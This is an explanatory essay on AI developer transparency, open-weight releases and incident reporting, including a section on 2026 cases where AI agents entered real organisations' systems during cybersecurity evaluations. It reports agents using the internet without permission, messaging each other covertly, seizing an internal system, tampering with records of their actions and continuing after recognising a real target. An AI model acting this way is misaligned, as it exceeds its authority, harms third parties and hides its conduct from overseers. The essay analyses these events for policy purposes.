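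Each edition has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for every indicator it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to misuse. For example, a company can get one point for disclosing its five largest sources of licensed data and another for disclosing a policy that protects whistleblowers.

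Two researchers independently score each company on each indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. They then send each company its draft scores, and the company can correct them or disclose new information. This stage raised the average score by almost ten points, so a company's result depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding.

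| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM came first in 2025 with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what they are building on. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI tied for last place, each scoring 14.

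The average score fell 17 points in a year and a half, but this is not a reliable measure of how much less transparent companies became, because the indicators and the set of companies also changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from older ones, making several of them stricter. They also added four companies that all scored 32 or less. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

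Companies do seem to have become somewhat less transparent. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to prepare a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Despite its high score, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, all of which it had disclosed the year before.

The individual indicators are more informative than the totals because they show that more companies disclosed risk thresholds than evidence about their models' risks. Seven of the 13 companies published thresholds for unacceptable risk, but only four evaluated their model's risks before releasing it and reported the results at release. Three published evidence of whether their safeguards worked, and only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

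EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes its models openly, criticized the first edition of the index soon after it appeared. It argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, and that companies would treat the score as a target. Each of 82 indicators had been satisfied by at least one company, so a company could score 82 by copying what others had written, without changing how it behaved. GPT-4 scored 48 although, in EleutherAI's view, OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it made the model. EleutherAI compared long documents about possible harms to a gun company's pamphlets on firearm injuries, which may be good practice but don't make the company more transparent.

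The critics acknowledged that they had a stake. They or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, a model they thought the index had marked unfairly. Some of their complaints apply mainly to research projects like theirs, which have no customers to monitor, but the complaint about copying does not depend on BLOOM-Z.

The first edition of the index anticipated part of this, warning that companies could game transparency. In 2025 Wan and colleagues conceded that earlier editions had given points for disclosures that weren't useful, such as a statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". A company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. To get a point for a reproducible evaluation, it must publish the code and prompts.

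This shows fairly well whether a disclosure is useful, but not whether it is true. IBM, for example, gets a point for disclosing that its model cost an estimated $10 million to build. That is much more useful than "text generation", but the researchers did not audit IBM's accounts. Published code is an exception, since anyone can run it and check whether it gives the reported result.

Two other features limit how useful the index is to someone concerned with catastrophic risk. All the indicators count equally, so disclosing how much water a training run used adds as much to a company's score as naming the outsiders who evaluated the model's risks. The index also covers only what companies tell the public, so a company gets no credit for detailed evidence it gives to METR or a government in confidence. A developer could therefore have a modest score despite having told the right experts a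 great deal, while a high score may mean only that a company has less to hide. The index is best used for finding out what a particular company doesn't publish.

### OpenAI's figures on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a previously undisclosed measure of its progress, according to posts that the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026) reproduces. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* described it as the kind of data that companies usually guard as a trade secret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admitted that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

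Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

A lower number means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. OpenAI measured its models on part of its own code that it had kept out of training.

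| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is a geometric mean calculated from OpenAI's rounded figures, again assuming natural logarithms. Pachocki associates these small numerical differences with large changes in what the models could do. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

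Outsiders could now judge how fast OpenAI's basic training was improving. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi noted that the figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He inferred that OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and became steep in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. The data also included an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, so the public, unusually, learned something about a system before its release.

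Outsiders could also compare one pair of companies. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data and both models divide text into tokens in the same way. Other companies divide text differently and have no access to OpenAI's code, so their scores would not be comparable without a common test.

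For the same reason, hardly anyone can check the figures. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubted this but noted that there was little test data. Outsiders can't rerun the test to settle the question. Perplexity also doesn't capture the improvement that comes from reasoning at length, as Pachocki himself points out. It measures only capability, so a company could publish excellent perplexity figures for a model that deceives its users.

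Several people called on Anthropic to publish its own numbers. Thezvi suggested that securities law might prevent this, because the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, although Microsoft is also listed. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, suspected that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contained equivalent figures, but said he had no inside information. If Calvin is right, METR could already use this measure to judge the pace of Anthropic's progress, while the public could not.

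## How transparency differs from open publication of research and models

Besides publishing figures about a model, a developer can release it as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. This alone doesn't make the developer fully transparent, because nobody can work out from the weights how the developer tested the model or what dangers it knew about.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its v3.2 model in December 2025, saying it was competitive with the best American models, though slightly behind them. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the system card did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run some and kept the results to itself, but outsiders had no way of knowing. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Claude's weights secret but publishes risk reports.

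Outsiders can still learn things about v3.2 that they can't learn about Claude. They can test a downloaded model for as long as they like and publish what they find without anyone's permission. This scrutiny doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, but it starts only after release, when people who want to misuse the model have it too. It also can't show whether DeepSeek looked for dangers before release, or how its own staff use the model. The weights are therefore more useful for judging whether the model is dangerous than for judging whether the developer is careful, which requires the developer to disclose what it did.

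Campaigners for openness often call it transparency. In an article supporting a petition for "Transparent AI", Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues make the same demand that Hibbard made in his objection to the Asilomar principles, but they mostly argue for open-source development. They want the world's computer scientists to search AI systems for vulnerabilities, which requires access to the systems. They also want people to know when an AI system is trying to sell them a product or a political candidate. A company could disclose this to its users without publishing any code, and publishing the code might not reveal it, since the same code can run a system that advises users honestly or one that covertly sells to them.

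### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have several options between secrecy and full publication. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access.

| Level | What an outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few outputs that the developer has picked | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | A smaller or more limited version first, and more over time | GPT-2 |
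| Hosted access | A website or app that answers requests | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| API access | A connection through which the outsider's own software can query the model, and sometimes train it further | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, to run, study and alter | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Staged release is a timetable for moving a model through the other levels of release. The timetable can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

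An API lets researchers learn more about a model than a website does, sometimes more than the developer intended. Solaiman mentions that people used EleutherAI's testing software to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. The developer can still see who is using the API and cut them off, which it can't do once they have downloaded the model. Solaiman concludes that more open releases make audits and outside research easier but risks harder to control.

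She also separates access to the model from two other things a developer might release: the evaluation results and data documentation that people need to analyse a model's risks, and the training code and settings they need to build a similar model. These categories overlap, but a company can publish its evaluation results at any level of access, even for a model it never releases. Most open-weight developers keep their training data and code secret, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, so their models are downloadable but not fully open.

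### The case for developing AGI in the open

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, preferred open development, which they practised in their own project, OpenCog. They admitted that their reasons were qualitative and that there were also reasons on the other side. Together with later advocates' arguments, their case has roughly these premises:

1. Outsiders will find flaws that a developer's own staff miss, and will help to fix them.
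2. It would be dangerous for a small group to control AGI, even if its members mean well.
3. Publication stops a small group from keeping that control.
4. Wider participation produces AI that serves more people.
5. People who would misuse published work gain less from it than everybody else does.

The argument about scrutiny comes from open-source software, where programmers quote Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In its *Open Innovation Principles for AI*, the AI Alliance similarly asks developers to enable community scrutiny of models, datasets and benchmarks where possible. But the law is about code that people can read, and nobody can read billions of weights in the same way, so outsiders mostly have to find a model's flaws by testing it. If they find one, the developer can train a better version, but people who prefer the flawed version can keep it. Scrutiny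 would work better for a fully open model, because outsiders could also look for the cause of a flaw in the training data.

Goertzel and Pitt distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone. Even a well-meaning group could lose control to a corrupt leader, an outside force or a defecting member. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. The danger seems real, but publication only partly removes it. Large models need expensive hardware, so whoever owns the most computers can still do far more with a published model than anyone else.

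There is better evidence that openness widens participation. Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues expected people in poorer countries to adapt open AI to local needs long before a corporation found it profitable. Richer users have benefited as well. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. It also quotes an executive at the software company Neo4j as saying that Hugging Face used open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026 because it couldn't access sufficiently capable closed ones.

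The premise about misuse has weakened the most. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that terrorists could copy an open AGI project and build something terrible. They were somewhat reassured that terrorist groups had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public, apparently because few of their members had the engineering skill. A capable model can now supply some of that skill. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

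### What a developer cannot undo

A company that hosts its own model can respond when somebody misuses it. Anthropic screens requests to Claude for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can close a user's account. According to *Media Monitor*, downloaded models have no such filters, nobody can revoke access to them, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to obey harmful requests.

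Transformer gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example of a release that nobody could reverse. After the model came out, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

Tests before release therefore matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, whose developer can add a safeguard later. A useful test would also cover a version whose safeguards have been trained away, since some users will make one. Transformer thought v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but complained that a developer who skips the tests won't notice when a later model is dangerous.

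Defenders of open models reply that closed ones are risky too. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that concerns about cybersecurity should apply to AI in general, and that restrictions on open models would threaten innovation and liberty. Closed models do cause harm: users can get around their safeguards just by wording requests cleverly, and OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face. Keeping weights secret doesn't prevent a developer from losing control of its own agents. But OpenAI could stop running those agents, whereas Z.ai can't stop anyone from running GLM-5.3.

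### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI was the first prominent developer to hold back a language model for fear of misuse. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the release, explains that the company worried about fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. At first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, or weights. It released a version with 355 million in May, followed by versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion, completing the release in nine months.

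OpenAI hoped to use the delay to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report. By the end of the delay, OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse. This doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile, because we would expect the same result whether the delay prevented misuse or the model was never very dangerous.

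Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do the same. The Stanford report described staged release as a good time for audits. It proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Solaiman found that restricted releases became more common in the following years, especially for powerful models from large companies. OpenAI, for example, offered GPT-3 only through its API.

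### When publication helps defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term for warning a software company about a flaw before telling the public. One of the Brown students objected that the delay before public disclosure is often only about a month. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that the comparison itself was misleading.

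They start by asking what attackers and defenders could do without the publication. Attackers gain little from it if they would have discovered the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps skilled teams, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model themselves.

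Defenders gain from publication if they learn something new from it, if a good defence exists, and if they can distribute that defence easily. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and computers install it automatically.

Many harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses that can't be patched like a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, relying on the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Software that detects AI output may help, but attackers can use it too. The developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles for research, found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. In the worst cases there is hardly any defence to share. A design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb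 but doesn't help its neighbour protect itself from one.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication in AI would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only the security benefits of publication, so their argument is not enough to decide whether to publish. The Firefox result suggests that even ordinary software may be less favourable to defenders than they assumed. GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, so the attackers' advantage came from the delay that automatic updates are supposed to keep short.

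### Bostrom on what to open and when

Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that some people who worry about AGI favour openness and others fear it. They disagree less once they specify what a developer would be open about. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) separately considered openness about science and source code, capabilities, goals, and safety techniques.

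In the short run, he considered almost any increase in openness desirable, because useful techniques would spread faster and more cheaply. The medium-run effects are less clear. A developer that chooses to publish more would probably speed up progress, but a rule requiring everyone to publish could reduce investment, because companies would earn less from their ideas.

Bostrom was concerned with two long-run problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever controls the AI to use it for the common good.

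| What a developer opens | Long-run effect, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | The race becomes closer, so the leader finds it harder to pause or to accept a safer but weaker system |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare better, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, since rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners |
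| Safety techniques | Good, provided that publishing them doesn't reveal too much else |

His main worry was that openness might make it harder for a leading developer to pause. Suppose making an AI system safe takes six months of work after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and still be first. If everyone has the same algorithms, its lead may be only a few weeks, and a less careful rival will overtake it while it does the work. A rival will also overtake it if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

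Openness also makes it less likely that one small group will take all the benefits of AGI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that the best defence was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom accepted that openness would have this effect, but doubted that many AI systems would keep each other under control. Systems built from the same published design might share the same flaw.

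A developer could publish its research and models while AGI is distant and stop when it comes close. OpenAI anticipated something similar in its 2018 Charter. But as Bostrom pointed out, if a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes, nobody can treat its openness as a commitment to share AGI.

Openness about capabilities and goals, as Bostrom describes it, is mostly a form of transparency. His warnings about the race apply mainly to openness about science and code, and only partly to openness about capabilities, though figures like OpenAI's on perplexity can inform rivals too. He did not discuss weights separately. He expected that developers who shared algorithms would still differ in computing power and data, but people who download weights don't need to train the model themselves.

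### How far open models lag behind

In autumn 2026, companies disagreed publicly about open models. Anthropic argued in a late-September report that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. *Media Monitor* describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as favouring caution, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as wanting the United States to develop more open models.

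Both companies had money at stake. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns were genuine, but companies like Anthropic and OpenAI were commercially vulnerable to cheaper models. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims independently, and the lag between open and closed models is one of the easier things to check.

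Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones as the time since the best closed models reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI put the average lag on its general capability index at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla of just over four months. The lag seems longer for hacking. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Hedlin writes that the gap is narrowing, but Epoch's two general estimates don't show this.

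The lag bears most directly on the security case. If the lag holds, a hacking ability that only closed models have today will be available to download in roughly half a year. Secrecy would then give defenders about that long to prepare, which is plenty of time to patch a browser but probably not enough to change how banks identify their customers over the phone.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that open-weight developers should not dismiss the effect of their own releases on the grounds that somebody else will soon publish a similar model, since every developer could use that excuse. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. That seems right before the first release of a dangerous model, but it is less convincing once an equally capable one is publicly available.

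The lag also affects the argument about concentrated power. When open models are only months behind, customers can switch to them, which limits what a leading company can demand. This would be less reassuring if AI began to speed up its own development, because a four-month lead could then give a company a much larger advantage than it does now.

A four-month lag is a problem for Bostrom's argument about pausing, because a leader that stopped for six months could find that freely available models had caught up, unless the developers of those models had been learning from the leader's models and slowed down too. But closed rivals are the more immediate obstacle. In Epoch's May table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's and Anthropic's best models about 156 or 157, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 about 152, so if OpenAI had paused, it would have lost its lead to another closed developer first.

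Open-weight developers usually finish a model months after closed developers have a comparable one, and this lag gives them a warning. Closed developers may already have published what their models could do, so open-weight developers can learn which dangers to test for before release. Before DeepSeek released v3.2, for example, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that their models were close to being able to help novices develop biological weapons. The lag does not affect whether outsiders find more flaws in published models or whether anyone can recall a dangerous one.

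## Reporting incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns

When a developer reports how its model went wrong, its rivals can check their own models for the same fault. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. In one case the developer told the public the next day, but in another the developer said nothing for about seven weeks, until a newspaper asked about it.

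An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something it had no authority to do, such as entering a stranger's computer. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but didn't, through luck or because somebody stopped it. The OECD's public monitor of AI events similarly distinguishes incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry that doesn't represent the organisation's official view, bases its classification on a malfunction that directly caused unauthorised access.

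The owner of an affected computer needs to hear about an incident first, so they can look for damage. A government may need to know so it can warn others, and the public needs enough information to judge the developer. A company can promptly inform one of them and neglect the others.

Companies like to announce new capabilities because customers and investors want to hear about them, so these announcements are poor evidence that a company would share bad news. Reporting a failure can drive away customers or bring a lawsuit, as California's suit over the Hugging Face attack shows. Failures are also easy to hide. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its models' intrusions hadn't noticed them, and Australia's government didn't detect an OpenAI agent in one of its health portals. If the developers had kept quiet, the affected organisations might never have found out.

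### Four cases from 2026

The dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, are in Australian time.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July (Hugging Face had reported an unidentified attacker on 16 July) |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
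| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July; one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | No date reported | 18 September, after a press inquiry |

These dates give the following delays. Where only the month of an event is known, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Case | Event to developer knowing | Knowing to telling those affected | Knowing to public | Event to public |
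|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7–9 days | Same day | 1 day | 8–10 days |
| Medicare | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | 97 days |
| Claude (earliest intrusion) | 85–114 days | 3 days | 6 days | 91–120 days |
| Gemini | About 2–3 months | Unknown | About 7 weeks | 110–140 days |

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew that its agents were responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and told the police, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Three days later, it traced the attack to itself.

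But OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced an alert to an evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took the system offline, and tests of the models' hacking ability resumed two days later, four days before the breach of Hugging Face began. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

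These incidents were near misses for people outside OpenAI, and news of them did not spread far inside the company either. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how significant the messages were. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's obligations to its nonprofit parent, could not establish whether anyone had told the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The campaign wants OpenAI to publish when the committee learned of each incident and what it did.

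The Medicare delay is harder to excuse. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email the next day, but the government added to the delay by taking nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

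Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had done so in July, when it announced the Hugging Face breach and promised a technical report later (OpenAI, 2026). A company can reasonably take a month to write a full account, but even a one-paragraph notice on the first day can help the owner of a vulnerable computer.

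Bot Mutiny counts 84 days between the intrusion and the email, but it dates the intrusion in universal time (18 June) and the email in Australian time (10 September). In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was nonetheless "deeply disappointed" by the delay.

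### Developers that look and developers that wait

OpenAI's disclosure of an intrusion prompted Anthropic to look for intrusions in its own evaluations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic started the review two days after OpenAI's announcement. It checked 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and encouraged other companies to carry out similar reviews. It later reported a fourth incident.

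A company that searches thoroughly for failures will have more to report than one that doesn't search. Readers who only count incidents would therefore penalize the more careful company. It makes more sense to ask how many runs a company examined and how long it took to report what it found.

Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests in which Gemini and Claude entered real systems, told Google and the other affected AI companies about the problem in late July. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google disclosed nothing until the newspaper asked in September. By then, Google was one of the only AI developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google did notify authorities, according to *Gemini hacked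 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* (Hindustan Times).

Google argued that it did not need to disclose the intrusions publicly because they caused no harm. It said that Gemini stopped each time once it identified the systems as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to look for flaws in its software. Google also held that its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

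The bug bounty comparison fails because a company that runs one has invited people to test its systems, and these three companies hadn't invited Gemini. Google's stronger point is that Gemini did stop, whereas one of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising that its target was real. But this is a reason to publish, because evidence about which models stop, and when, would help other developers, and outsiders can't check Google's account of Gemini's good behaviour without seeing the records.

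On 16 September, two days before Google's confirmation, OpenAI published an incident reporting framework and six previously undisclosed examples of models acting against the company's intentions. Publishing smaller failures like these is useful because it shows that a company discloses problems without waiting for a newspaper or a victim to discover them.

### What the reporting laws would have required

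California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours rather than 15 days for reporting safety incidents.

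Companies sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send a first report to the European Commission's AI Office within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

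Applied to OpenAI's two cases, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Rule | Hugging Face (known 20 July) | Medicare (known by 12 August) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 4 August, if it was a critical safety incident | 27 August, on the same condition |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | Not in force; would have been 23 July | Not in force; would have been 15 August |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July, if the Code covered the models | 17 August, on the same condition |

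The conditions in SB 53 matter more than the dates. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported any of these in either case. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

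The Hugging Face breach might qualify. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception, and OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records of what they had done. But it found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the grading software. The Medicare incident is a weaker candidate, because the model is known to have ignored a website's refusals, not to have deceived OpenAI. It is unknown whether OpenAI reported either incident, because the Office keeps such reports confidential.

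It is also unclear whether the EU Code applied. The AI Act covers models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which strengthens the case for reporting that breach. The agent in the Medicare portal was also internal, and the portal is in Australia.

Under any of these rules, even a report filed on time would have gone to officials in California, New York or the EU. None of the rules requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computer its model entered, so Services Australia would have depended on one of those officials to pass the message on. A reporting duty aimed at such cases should therefore require developers to notify the victim too, with a short first notice due within perhaps a day or two.

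A short deadline also does little to speed up reports of incidents that nobody notices. Anthropic didn't learn of its earliest case for at least 85 days, then told the public six days later. The deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that never reviews its records doesn't have to report the incidents in them. To shorten the longest delays, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and search past runs.

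What counts as discovery also matters. If OpenAI's reporting period had started on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal system, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Three days' warning might not have been enough for officials to prevent the attack, but it would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to ask why the tests had resumed. This would only work if the duty to report covered near misses, which California's definition mostly leaves out.

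### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The American aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database, and they send out alerts about hazards.

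To encourage reporting, the regulator will also generally not fine pilots or suspend their licences for breaking a rule unintentionally if they report it within ten days, even if it learns of the violation some other way. Pilots can't use the system to escape punishment for crimes or accidents, and airlines still have to report accidents separately.

A similar system for AI would have suited the warnings at OpenAI in May, June and early July. A member of the team that noticed the agents' messages could have described them to a neutral body, whose analysts could have asked other developers whether they had seen anything similar. The system would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because by then the agents had broken into another company.

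Such a system would need a body separate from the regulator to receive reports, with secure premises and staff who understand how companies train models. Regulators would have to promise not to punish people for honest mistakes they report. Anthropic already follows a "blameless postmortem culture" in its own investigations, looking for faults in the process rather than somebody to blame. But one company can't promise that regulators or courts will do the same.

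Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a description of an unusual model or a very large training run could identify the company and perhaps the team. The neutral body might have to publish only general lessons, and wait until it could combine reports from several companies. Staff would also need permission to make reports, since a confidentiality agreement could otherwise forbid it.

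### Whom employees may tell

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's requirements on frontier AI.

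A developer may not punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, or use a contract or policy to prevent them from reporting it. A confidentiality agreement can still forbid them to give trade secrets to a journalist or a rival, but it can't stop a safety researcher from taking evidence of such a danger to the Attorney General. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give each person who reports through it a monthly update on the investigation.

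The provision doesn't cover an engineer with unrelated duties who discovers a danger. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe that somebody has broken a law or regulation. Some dangerous decisions in AI development are legal. Federal trade secrets law offers narrower protection, allowing employees to disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

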